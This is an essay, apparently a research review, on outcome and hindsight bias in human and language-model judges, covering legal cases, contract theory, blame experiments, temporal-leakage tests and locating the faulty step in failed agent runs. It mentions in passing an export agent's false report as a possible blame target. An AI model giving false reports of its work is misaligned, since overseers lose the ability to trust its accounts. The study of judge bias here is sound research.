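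In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, mock jurors judged a city whose drawbridge had trapped debris and flooded a bakery. Sanchirico points out that the city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so jurors could reasonably assume that it knew more about the danger than they did. Some of the gap between the jurors' judgments and those of people who decided without knowing the outcome may therefore have come from fair inference rather than bias.

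Courts disagree about when to allow such inferences. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case in which a police officer had shot and killed a driver who reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. A search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not consider the result of the search, because the officer could not have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

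Wittlin's own rule is that an outcome supports one side's account to the extent that the outcome is more likely under that account than under the other side's, which is the comparison used in Bayes' rule. The dissenters therefore have a point, since a man without a gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. If a clear video had shown the movement, the search would have added little or nothing to the evidence of what the officer saw.

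### Paying for results

Economists reached a similar standard by asking when an employer should make pay depend on a piece of information. In their standard model, the employer (the "principal") sees an outcome that depends on both luck and the effort of a worker (the "agent"), but cannot see the effort. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that a second signal, such as a supervisor's report, allows a better contract if and only if it provides information about effort that the outcome does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

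Write *x* for the outcome, *y* for the second signal and *a* for effort, and let *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) be the probability of seeing both *x* and *y* at a given level of effort. The signal is worthless if this probability splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*)

Effort appears only in the second factor, which doesn't contain *y*. Once the employer knows *x*, the signal is equally likely at every level of effort, so it gives the employer no further information about effort.

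In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman maintains a machine that may break down because of a part he looks after or one he cannot control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the failed part was outside his control. Similarly, if a natural disaster destroys a crop, the harvest is no evidence of how hard the farm workers tried, and Holmstrom would hold them responsible only for the share of the risk they would have carried anyway.

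Judging a decision from a full record reverses the roles of the two signals. The judge already sees the choice, *c*, and has to decide whether the result, *r*, adds anything about the chooser. In the two-tool example,

P(*c*, *r* | chooser) = P(*r* | *c*) · P(*c* | chooser)

The chance of each result depends on the tool and not on who called it, so the result provides no evidence about the caller. This is why the 0.10 cancelled out earlier.

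Holmstrom proved that even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative and costs nothing to collect and use, so the principle doesn't justify a general rule of ignoring outcomes. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the analysis to contracts that Holmstrom's mathematical method does not cover. The main exceptions are practical. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal may be worthless if the contract cannot respond to it, for example because the worker's pay is already at its minimum.

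However, an employer can pay a worker less after a bad outcome without thinking the worker was lazy. In Holmstrom's model, the employer can work out how much effort the contract will produce, but still ties pay to the outcome because otherwise the worker would have less reason to try. This reason no longer applies once the employer can see the effort and reward it directly.

### Punishing bad luck in plain sight

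Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested what people do when they can see another person's effort perfectly. They assigned 266 students to be employers or workers, though the instructions called them only "Blue" and "Green" players. The employer started with one winning number on a six-sided die and won $6 if the die landed on a winning number. The worker could buy the employer up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each. The employer saw how many the worker had bought and could then pay to reduce the worker's earnings by up to $4, at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. The pairs changed at random after every round.

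In the main version, employers knew how many numbers the worker had bought and also saw the roll before deciding on a punishment, so they could learn nothing more about the worker's effort from the roll. Brownback and Kuhn later had 99 people online with no stake in the roll make the same decision for a smaller fee.

| | Employers | Uninvolved third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Average punishment if the worker bought nothing and the roll lost | $1.99 | $1.06 |
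| Change if the roll won | −$0.67 | −$0.28 |
| Change for each number the worker bought | −$0.36 | −$0.20 |

A winning roll protected a worker from employers as much as buying nearly two extra numbers would have. Among both employers and third parties, luck had the same effect as a change in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Employers who had lost were poorer than their workers and may have been disappointed or wanted to narrow the gap. The third parties are therefore an important comparison, because they had lost nothing and were poorer than the workers whatever the roll.

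When employers had to choose a punishment before seeing the roll, each number the worker bought reduced it by $0.57 instead of $0.36. This made their punishments 58% more responsive to effort, although chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Few employers tried to avoid seeing the roll. When they could choose, about 90% looked if it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. Workers seemed to understand better than employers how seeing the roll affected punishment. Those who could decide whether the employer saw the roll before punishing revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses.

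Brownback and Kuhn suspected that luck affects what people believe about a worker. They showed another 100 people one round and paid them for accurately guessing how many numbers the worker had bought on average over the whole experiment. A winning roll raised their guesses by 0.16 numbers, and each number they saw the worker buy raised them by 0.46. A winning roll therefore changed the guesses about a third as much as a purchased number did. It changed third parties' punishments as much as 1.4 purchased numbers did, so mistaken beliefs probably explain only part of the bias.

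Misdirected punishment also affected how many numbers workers bought in the next round. Each extra dollar of punishment led workers who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more, and those who had bought all four to buy 0.19 fewer.

### How far ignorance excuses a judge

People often defend judging by results by pointing out that judges rarely know everything. This is a good defence when the decision maker had information that the judge lacks, and it is strongest when results depend closely on decisions. For example, a careful agent might always choose the more reliable of two tools, A, while a careless agent chooses between A and B at random. If A worked 99.9% of the time and B worked 60%, a single failure would lower the probability that the agent was careful from 50% to about 0.5%. If A worked 90% of the time and B worked 88%, the same failure would lower it only to 48%. Harris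 and Raviv (1979) describe the extreme case, in which an employer who is certain how the payoff depends on the worker's action gains nothing by monitoring the action. A program that always crashes when it contains a certain mistake is close to this extreme, so a judge can infer a good deal from the crash.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that outcomes can be informative even to a judge who has all the evidence. He imagines someone who has complete data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two versions of a statistical formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first version is much more likely to be right, so the outcome helps the analyst interpret the data they already had.

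This argument could justify some of what Fischhoff found. A reader who was very unsure what the passage implied might think an ideal reader would be equally likely to give an ending a 4% or a 36% chance, which averages to 20%. Learning that this ending happened would make the 36% figure nine times as likely as the 4% figure and raise the average to about 33%, doubling the odds. That is a lot of doubt, though perhaps not too much for 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The argument applies less well to the students whom Fischhoff asked to answer as if they had not known the ending. Sanchirico, who defends many uses of outcomes, agrees that it is irrational to let the outcome affect that answer.

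Hedden accepts that people can shift their judgements too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. The defence is also weak when the judge has a clear and complete record. Brownback and Kuhn's participants knew how many winning numbers the worker had bought, and a judge who reads that A works 90% of the time isn't relying on memory of a formula.

Sanchirico also warns that removing the bias could make a judge less accurate. Suppose that a judge without the bias would still give too little weight to a failure, and would lower the probability that the person was careful to 40% when the right answer was 29%. A bias that lowered the estimate by another ten points would bring it to 30%, closer to the right answer.

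### What a fair test holds fixed

In the simplest outcome-swap test, the judge's rating should not shift at all when the outcome changes. For that to hold, the judge must have everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the options, their costs and the choice, and must know that the decision maker had no other information. The record should also state the odds. If the judge has to work out the odds from a long log, it may reasonably use the outcome to check its reading of the log, as Hedden argues.

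When researchers tell judges the odds, the test measures only outcome bias. To test for hindsight bias, researchers have to withhold the odds, ask judges to estimate them while ignoring the result, and compare their estimates with those of judges who never saw the result, as Fischhoff did.

When a test shows judges the same decision with different outcomes, both outcomes must be possible under the stated odds, and nothing else in the record should change. If the failed version includes an error message showing that the tool's maker had announced months earlier that it would withdraw the tool, the judge also learns something about what the agent could have known. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers varied the facts of past cases separately from their recorded outcomes and found that the two pushed the models' decisions in opposite directions.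 A test that changed both at once could have found no effect.

Rewriting a record can also change more than the researcher intended. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), researchers rewrote answers to change their sentiment and recorded whether model judges reversed their verdicts. Differences between the test items explained 90% of the variation in reversals, and some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict. Either those items were hard for any model or the rewrites had changed more than the sentiment. The researchers say they would need human judgments of the same items to find out which.

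The wording of the question has to stay the same too, and it should ask whether the choice was sound given what the agent knew, not whether it helped. Even then, some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger model's. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that this order effect had almost disappeared in the 2026 judges tested, but other irrelevant features still swayed them. Researchers therefore need to show judges the same record with the same ending more than once, so they can subtract the ordinary inconsistency. They also need a version without an ending to tell which of the two endings moves the verdict, and the replication of the heart case lacked one.

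When a record cannot be complete, researchers have to calculate the correct shift instead of assuming it is zero. For the operator who sees only the morning message, the probability that the agent is careful should be 26 points higher after a success than after a failure. A judge in the same position is overreacting to the outcome if its answers differ by 40 points, and ignoring evidence if they don't differ at all.

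## How language models judge blame and foreseeability once told the outcome

Researchers have tested language models with the kind of stories psychologists use to study blame in people. In an early experiment with models from 2023, learning the outcome shifted the models' ratings far more than it shifts people's. The few tests of newer models address different questions, and the most closely controlled one found small shifts in the opposite direction.

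### Four models from 2023

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on human judgment with OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b and Google's Gemini Pro. Two of the eight concern hindsight. To introduce them, the researchers describe two friends who drive home equally drunk. John hits and severely injures a pedestrian, while Paul gets home without incident. People often judge John more harshly, at least partly because knowing about the accident makes them overestimate how likely it was.

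Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) ran the original human experiments. In one, participants first estimated how likely a bad outcome was, and how likely it should have seemed to the person in the story. They then learned whether the bad outcome had occurred, and gave six ratings. Two repeated the probability questions, one about the actual risk and one about how much reason the person had to expect no harm. The other four concerned recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

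Kneer and Skoczeń hoped that the first estimates would anchor the later ones. The two groups' first estimates did not differ significantly. People who then read the bad ending gave higher ratings on both probability questions and on negligence, blame and punishment. The largest of these effects was *d* = 0.83.

Almeida and colleagues followed the same order with the models. They first asked for the two probabilities. The next prompt contained that question, the model's answer, one of the endings and the six questions. Because the prompt included the model's forecast, any change in its answers was not a failure of memory. The ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 differed significantly between endings on all six questions, with *d* between 1.43 and 5.97. Gemini Pro's ratings differed only on the two probability questions, with *d* of 3.00 and 2.70.

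*d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. When *d* is 0.83, the average person who read the bad ending gives a higher rating than about 80% of those who read the harmless one. When *d* is 1.43, that figure is about 92%, and when it is 5.97, the two sets of ratings hardly overlap.

A large *d* can come from a wide gap or a narrow spread, and the models' answers had a narrow spread. Their standard deviation averaged 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people, so a one-point gap gives a *d* of about 1.1 for the models and 0.6 for people. With the models' spread, the largest human effect would have been about 1.5 instead of 0.83. The narrower spread is therefore enough to explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest, unless answers to the questions with the largest effects barely varied.

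The spread in people's ratings reflects disagreement between individuals, whereas a hundred answers from GPT-4 are a hundred samples from one judge. How much those answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model departs from its most probable answer. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from its default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers varied so little. At a lower temperature, the same average ratings would probably have produced an even larger *d*. The results are therefore better evidence that the ending reliably shifted the models' ratings than that it shifted them seven times as far as people's.

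Many trials also failed to produce valid answers. Out of 100 trials per model, GPT-4 gave valid answers in 99, Claude 2.1 in 77, Llama 2 in 54 and Gemini Pro in 28. Llama 2's probability estimates differed between the two groups (*d* = 0.60) even before it had seen an ending, when both groups had the same story. One possible reason is that the ending affected which trials later produced valid answers and so stayed in the data.

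The researchers told the models to answer with numbers and not explain their reasoning, but developers use many model judges differently today. All four models are also long out of date.

### Both endings at once

In another of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, each participant saw both endings before rating either, a method psychologists also use to reduce bias. The ending then had only a small effect on ratings, except those of blame and punishment.

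The models responded to this differently. GPT-4's ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between endings, but it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. Gemini Pro showed no significant difference on any question, though only 27 of its trials were valid. For Llama 2, the ending had a larger effect than before on every question except the one about how likely harm should have seemed to the person in the story.

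Claude 2.1 fell in between. Its estimate of the actual risk no longer depended significantly on the ending, but its other five ratings did.

| Claude 2.1's rating | *d* when it saw one ending | *d* when it saw both |
|---|---|---|
| How likely harm should have seemed | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

GPT-4's results separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. It put the risk at exactly 50% for both endings in all 99 valid trials, so a mistaken estimate of the risk cannot explain why it blamed one person more. However, 50% may have been a stock answer to a question with no clear solution, in which case the results are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would treat a risk that it could estimate.

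Whether assigning more blame after an injury is a mistake is also debatable. Someone can think that John and Paul made equally bad decisions and still believe that John deserves a heavier punishment because he injured someone. Recklessness and negligence are closer to decision quality, since they concern how a person behaved given the risk. GPT-4's judgments of both were affected by the outcome when it saw only one outcome, but not when it saw both.

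A judge of an agent's run normally sees only one ending, so the first experiment is more relevant. Part of the shift in that experiment could be reasonable, because an accident is some evidence about details the story leaves out, such as how fast someone drove. But this cannot easily justify ratings that hardly overlap.

### What newer tests have found

Nobody appears to have repeated Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. Nakayashiki tested eleven models on chance failures, but looked at the lessons the models wrote, not how much they blamed anyone. Other researchers have tested models for hindsight bias with different materials.

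In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote a pair of templates that differed only in the detail meant to trigger it, then had GPT-4o fill in the rest from 200 business scenarios, producing 1,000 tests per bias. They found all 30 biases in at least some of the models.

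Their scoring method makes it hard to tell how strong a bias is. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are a model's answers to the two versions and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are reference values, the score is

*m* = *k* × (|*a*₁ − *y*₁| − |*a*₂ − *y*₂|) / max(|*a*₁ − *y*₁|, |*a*₂ − *y*₂|)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose one answer matches its reference value exactly and the other is one step away on the answer scale. The fraction is then 1 or −1, as it would be if the second answer were five steps away. The score is therefore better at showing that an answer moved, and in which direction, than at showing how far.

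*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura and colleagues, September 2026) examines how seeing a patient's future data affects a model's judgment. According to Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), the study compared clinical timelines and found that models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Such a shift is an error only if the question is what a doctor could have concluded at the time.

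Jhang also ran a hindsight test on models from 2026, after publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan. Each of the 90 test items describes an everyday situation and two possible results. For example, an item might say that a glass fell off a table and ask about "it broke" and "it bounced". A model first estimated how likely each result was. In separate calls with no memory of the first, Jhang told it that one of the results had happened and instructed it to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.

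Jhang's measure, *b*, is the average change for the two results:

*b* = ½ × [(*H*₁ − *F*₁) + (*H*₂ − *F*₂)]

*F* is the probability the model gave a result in foresight, and *H* is the probability it gave after reading that the result had happened. If a model's probability rose from 80% in foresight to 84% in hindsight for breaking, and from 15% to 21% for bouncing, *b* would be the average increase, (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 points. Hindsight bias makes *b* positive.

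For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, *b* was negative, meaning that the models gave a result a slightly lower probability after learning that it had happened. Based on the statistical bounds, the average drop was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for the low and high settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In Fischhoff's experiment with the same kind of instruction, people's estimates were 9.2 points too high.

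The instruction to set the result aside caused part of the drop in two cases. When Jhang asked the same question without it, the answers were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. These models may overcorrect when told to ignore something. Jhang does not settle on a cause, and notes that the models may have seen the items in training, that the wording of the hindsight question may matter, and that the foresight estimates were noisy.

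The answer format also mattered. Jhang sometimes asked for five estimates with weights instead of a single number and took the weighted average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting, this raised *b* by 4.5 points, more than the minimum drop Jhang had found for any model. A measurement of a judge's hindsight bias in one answer format may therefore not hold for another.

These results do not show that newer models are free of the problem Almeida and colleagues found. Nobody in Jhang's items takes a risk, and the models did not have to judge anyone. Almeida and colleagues did not tell their models to ignore the ending. The two tests differ in their models, stories, instructions and questions, any of which could account for the different results.

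### Learning from text written after the event

A model could plausibly show hindsight bias because it learned the bias from text written after events, because it has difficulty setting aside what it knows, or because it imitates people's moral judgments. The second explanation has the most direct evidence, since researchers have measured that difficulty in models. The other two rely more on inference.

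Language models are trained on text, and much of the writing about any important event dates from after it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in the news that could bias a reader, lists typical signs of hindsight bias, such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and "they should have known". Another sign is citing early warnings without mentioning how uncertain things were at the time. A model trained on many such passages may have learned that bad outcomes usually follow ignored warnings.

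Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can study hindsight bias by comparing what an article said before and after an event. These comparisons have found hindsight bias in articles about disasters but not in articles about other kinds of events, such as elections. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) followed this up with one field study and three experiments.

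Von der Beck found that readers can pick up hindsight bias from Wikipedia articles. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people in six countries, and then 144 people in two countries, read an article about the Fukushima nuclear plant written either before or after the 2011 disaster. They then estimated how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the disaster had been. Reading the later version increased hindsight bias.

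If models learn the bias in a similar way, the Wikipedia comparisons suggest that it should be stronger for disasters than for ordinary or happy events. This would fit the difference between Almeida and colleagues' results and Jhang's, since only Almeida and colleagues' involved serious harm. But this is a guess made after seeing both results, and it needs a test that varies only how bad the outcome is.

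Medical records can reveal a lot about an outcome without stating it. Developers often test diagnostic models on case descriptions written by a person, or rewritten by a model, after the diagnosis was known. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared such descriptions with ones they assembled mainly from what hospital staff recorded when a patient arrived. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for each of 1,053 emergency patients.

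| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of what was on record at arrival | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% |

Deleting diagnosis names lowered all three figures by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps between them about the same. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut), still pointed to the answer. A writer who knows the diagnosis can select the symptoms that fit it, much as Fischhoff's readers gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending.

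Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Some of the extra information in the later texts was available at the time, since the records from arrival did not include the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor at the bedside would have heard. The study also measured how well models diagnose, not whether they exaggerate how obvious a diagnosis was. It shows that text written afterwards contains traces of the outcome and that models can use them. A judge that reads a summary of an agent's run instead of the original record may be exposed to similar traces.

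None of this shows that training on text written after events causes a model's hindsight bias. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on text written before a set of events and one on text written after them, and giving both the same new stories, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Difficulty setting known information aside

To ignore an outcome, a judge has to reason as if they didn't know it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured how well models do this with facts they learned in training. They told a model to suppose it was a certain date and gave it a task to do using only what was known by then. They counted an answer as leakage if it used later information.

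In one task, the model had to predict a company's share price a year ahead. Liu, Wei and colleagues first checked that the model could recall the real price, then counted a prediction within 3% of that price as leakage. In another task, they asked for the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as a shipwreck, and set the supposed current date a week, a month or a year before the event. The remaining tasks were to list facts about a topic and to name notable research papers from before the cutoff.

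The table shows the percentage of leakage when the prompt gave only the supposed date and when it also included an instruction not to use later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price in a year | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event one week ahead | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one year ahead | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
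| Facts about a topic | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Research papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The instruction greatly reduced leakage for share prices but hardly reduced it for facts about a topic. For research papers, two of the three models leaked more when given the instruction. Asking a model to check its own answer for later information and try again often worked better, but leakage still occurred for at least 38% of the papers. Leakage was higher for events close to the supposed date, and the researchers suggest that models have trouble telling whether such events fall before or after it.

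A model can avoid leakage and still make a poor forecast. Liu, Wei and colleagues compared the models' share-price predictions with those of human analysts. GPT-4o's predictions differed from the analysts' by an average of about $72 without the instruction and about $491 with it. GPT-4o had stopped giving the real price, but its new answers were not what a well-informed person would have predicted at the time. The other two models' predictions moved only slightly further from the analysts'.

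The wording of the questions may have caused some of the leakage. A model asked "What was the exact date when" a ship ran aground can infer that the shipwreck has happened, whatever the date is supposed to be. Only declining counted as correct, so a model that answered may have misread the task even if it was capable of ignoring later events.

The models in *ExAnte* had learned the later facts in training, whereas a model judging in hindsight reads the outcome in its prompt. Jhang's experiment is closer to that situation, and its newer models did not give inflated probabilities when told to set the result aside. The three models in *ExAnte* date from 2024. The two studies suggest that a model may fail to ignore something it knows, or may overcorrect when it tries. Either way, its answer can differ from the one it would have given without the information.

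### Imitating people's moral judgments

Models may also show outcome effects because people do. All four models that Almeida and colleagues tested had learned from human writing and had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. If most people think John deserves more blame than Paul, raters could prefer answers that blame John more.

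Almeida and colleagues reasoned that if models closely match people, they should show the same effects at about the same size. When the models saw one ending, the average ratings of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 correlated strongly with people's (0.71 to 0.84). But the effects were much larger in the models than in people, and the models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with people's.

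A model that imitates human judgments could still show larger effects than people do. Another experiment in the set uses a story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 23% said he had helped intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always said the harm was intentional and never said the help was. A model that always gives the most common human answer turns a majority opinion into a unanimous one. If this also happens with blame, a moderate tendency among people would become a very large *d* in a model.

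In other cases, the models differ from people. When Almeida and colleagues showed both endings, the effects shrank for people but grew for Llama 2 on most questions. In an experiment on consent, people rated consent as slightly more valid when someone could have thought a decision through but hadn't than when they had. The models ranked these two cases in the opposite order. Imitation therefore explains some of what these models do, but it is a poor guide to how a particular model will answer a new question.

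Some newer evidence suggests that models judge responsibility much as people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) concerns patients whose own behaviour harms their health. Models and people did not differ significantly on whether a patient was responsible for the behaviour. On whether the patient was responsible for the resulting disease, or for losing access to treatment, models that reason before answering gave answers close to people's, while other models assigned noticeably less responsibility. Many of the models also gave the same answer in most trials, so the lack of variety that inflated *d* in 2023 persists. Because the experiment did not compare different outcomes of the same behaviour, it cannot show whether models also share people's hindsight bias.

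Comparing a model before and after training on human feedback would help separate imitation from the influence of after-the-fact writing. If the outcome affected blame much more after this training, people's preferences would be a likely cause. If the effect was already present before it, the more likely source would be the text the model first learned from, although that text also contains people's moral judgments.

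## Which step a language model blames when an agent fails

A judge can assign the right amount of blame and still put it on the wrong step. Knowing that a run ended badly gives the judge a reason to look for a step to blame, but the judge can't tell from the ending alone whether that should be, for example, the export agent's failed call to tool A or its later false report.

### The later of two coin tosses

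People often fault the event that came last, even when an earlier one mattered just as much. In an experiment by Miller and Gunasegaram (1990), Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win £1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, so neither wins. A different toss by either player would have won the game, and neither could control his coin. Yet more than 80% of participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail, according to *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* (Byrne, Culhane and Tasso, 1995).

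Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues report in *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* that, when the coins did not match, 92% of participants thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the second was to blame the first. Participants were predicting the players' reactions, so the figure doesn't show that 92% would have blamed the second player themselves.

Spellman (1997) suggested that people track how much each event changes the chance of the result. The chance of winning is 50% before the game and still 50% after Jones tosses, because Cooper can match either face. Cooper's toss then reduces it to zero. By this measure, Cooper is to blame for the whole loss. A developer who scored an agent's steps by how much each one changed the chance of success would assign blame the same way.

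Byrne and colleagues instead think that people treat the first event as the background for interpreting the second, and so leave it alone when they imagine alternatives. To test this, they wrote a version with playing cards in which a technical problem interrupts a game show after Jones has drawn a black card. The show restarts and Jones draws again. If people simply undo whatever is freshest in memory, they should undo the other player's draw whichever card Jones draws the second time. But the preference for undoing the later event disappeared when Jones's second card differed from his first, which counts against freshness in memory as the only explanation.

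The pattern is weaker in everyday stories. In *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*, Segura and McCloy (2003) asked 132 students how a woman might have avoided a car accident by skipping one of her activities that morning. When the story listed nine activities, 26% of students chose the last one and no more than 10% chose any other. With three activities, 29% chose the last and 19% chose the first, a gap that could be due to chance. The type of activity also mattered. In a second experiment with nine activities, one was reading a magazine and the other eight were household tasks. Students chose the magazine 40% of the time when it came last, 31% when it came first and 19% when it came in the middle.

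In all of these stories, the events do not cause one another. When each event leads to the next, people often rate earlier events as more important instead. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe a study by Wells, Taylor and Turtle (1987) in which a chain of mishaps makes someone late, and people rated the earliest mishap as the most important cause. Other researchers have found that people rate later events higher even in causal chains.

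In their own experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues had 41 people divide blame among three athletes who competed in turn for a team that needed 15 points to qualify. When all three had the same low score and the team could still have qualified before the third one competed, the third received about as much blame as the other two. When the team could no longer qualify by then, the third received about 2 points less blame on a ten-point scale.

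An agent's run is mostly a causal chain, since what the agent does at step 9 depends on what it saw at step 3. A model judge that picked up human habits of blame could therefore lean towards early steps as easily as late ones. The human experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of knowing the outcome, because none of these comparisons is between a failure and a success. They show where people place blame once they know that something went wrong.

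### Finding the fault in a failed run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the step that made a run fail. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents trying to answer real-world questions. A program assembled most of the teams, one for each question, and these teams' runs lasted at most ten steps. Fewer than 60 of the failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose runs lasted 5 to 130 steps.

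A run can contain many mistakes that make no difference, so the researchers defined a decisive error. Take a failed run, replace the mistake at step *t* with a correct action, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it to follow correctly. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake at step *t* was decisive. When a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark counts only the earliest:

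*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns failure into success

Blaming the earliest error is a convention. If a coin toss could count as a mistake, this rule would blame Jones, whereas most people expect Cooper to get the blame. An agent that misreads a date at step 2 and ignores a warning about it at step 8 has had two chances to save the run, but a judge that names step 8 gets no credit for finding a real fault.

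The wording of the question can also change which step gets blamed. Gerstenberg and colleagues cite a case studied by Mandel (2003) in which someone takes a fatal dose of poison but dies in a car crash before the poison works. People name the crash as the cause of death. Mandel suggests that people explaining a result look for an event that was enough to produce it, while people considering how to prevent it look for an event that was necessary for it. The definition in Who&When is about prevention, so a judge who reads "responsible for the failure" as a question about causes may answer a different question than the annotators did.

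Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each was unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed. The experts knew that every run had failed, so their labels are hindsight judgments too, and any bias they share with a model judge would raise the judge's score.

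The researchers questioned the judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, in three ways:

- In the first, the judge reads the whole run and names the agent and the step.
- In the second, it reads one step at a time, says whether that step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- In the third, it says which half of the run contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

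They tried each method with and without the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to answer. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, first without the correct answer and then with it.

| Method | Right agent, assembled teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole run at once | 51.1 → 54.3 | 53.4 → 55.2 | 13.5 → 12.5 | 3.5 → 5.3 |
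| One step at a time | 26.0 → 35.2 | 32.8 → 34.5 | 15.3 → 25.5 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 → 44.1 | 36.2 → 51.7 | 16.6 → 24.0 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

When the judge read the whole run, it was best at identifying the agent at fault but worst at identifying the step. On the assembled teams, this method found the right step less often than random guessing would. Something in the run may have led the judge to the wrong step, but the difference is only about eight runs.

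Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that having the correct answer helped every method on every measure, but in their figures scores rose in nine of twelve comparisons, stayed the same in one, and fell by about one run in each of the other two. The gains were largest for repeated halving, which named the right agent 14 to 16 percentage points more often when it had the answer.

This gain is not a sign of outcome bias, because the correct answer helps the judge find where the run went wrong. A judge who knows that the answer is 1912 can look for the step where the agents settled on 1921. In both conditions, the judge knew the run had failed, so the comparison cannot show how that knowledge affects its judgment. GPT-4o's low accuracy on this benchmark is evidence that it was poor at finding the faulty step, but it could be poor at this without being biased by the result.

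The comparison between the first two methods is more suggestive. One judge reads a step at a time and commits to an answer without seeing what follows, while the other reads the whole run before answering. The step-by-step judge named the right step more often in all four comparisons, with the widest margin (25.5% against 12.5%) on the short runs. The researchers attribute this to models' difficulty retrieving details from long texts. Length seems a weaker explanation for runs of ten steps or fewer, though a single step can be long.

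However, the methods differ in more than what the judge sees. The step-by-step judge stops at the first mistake it finds, which resembles the benchmark's rule of counting the earliest decisive error. It also considers each step separately, using about five times as many tokens on the Magentic-One runs. A cleaner test would give a judge the same run with and without its final steps, ask the same question, and check whether it blames a different step.

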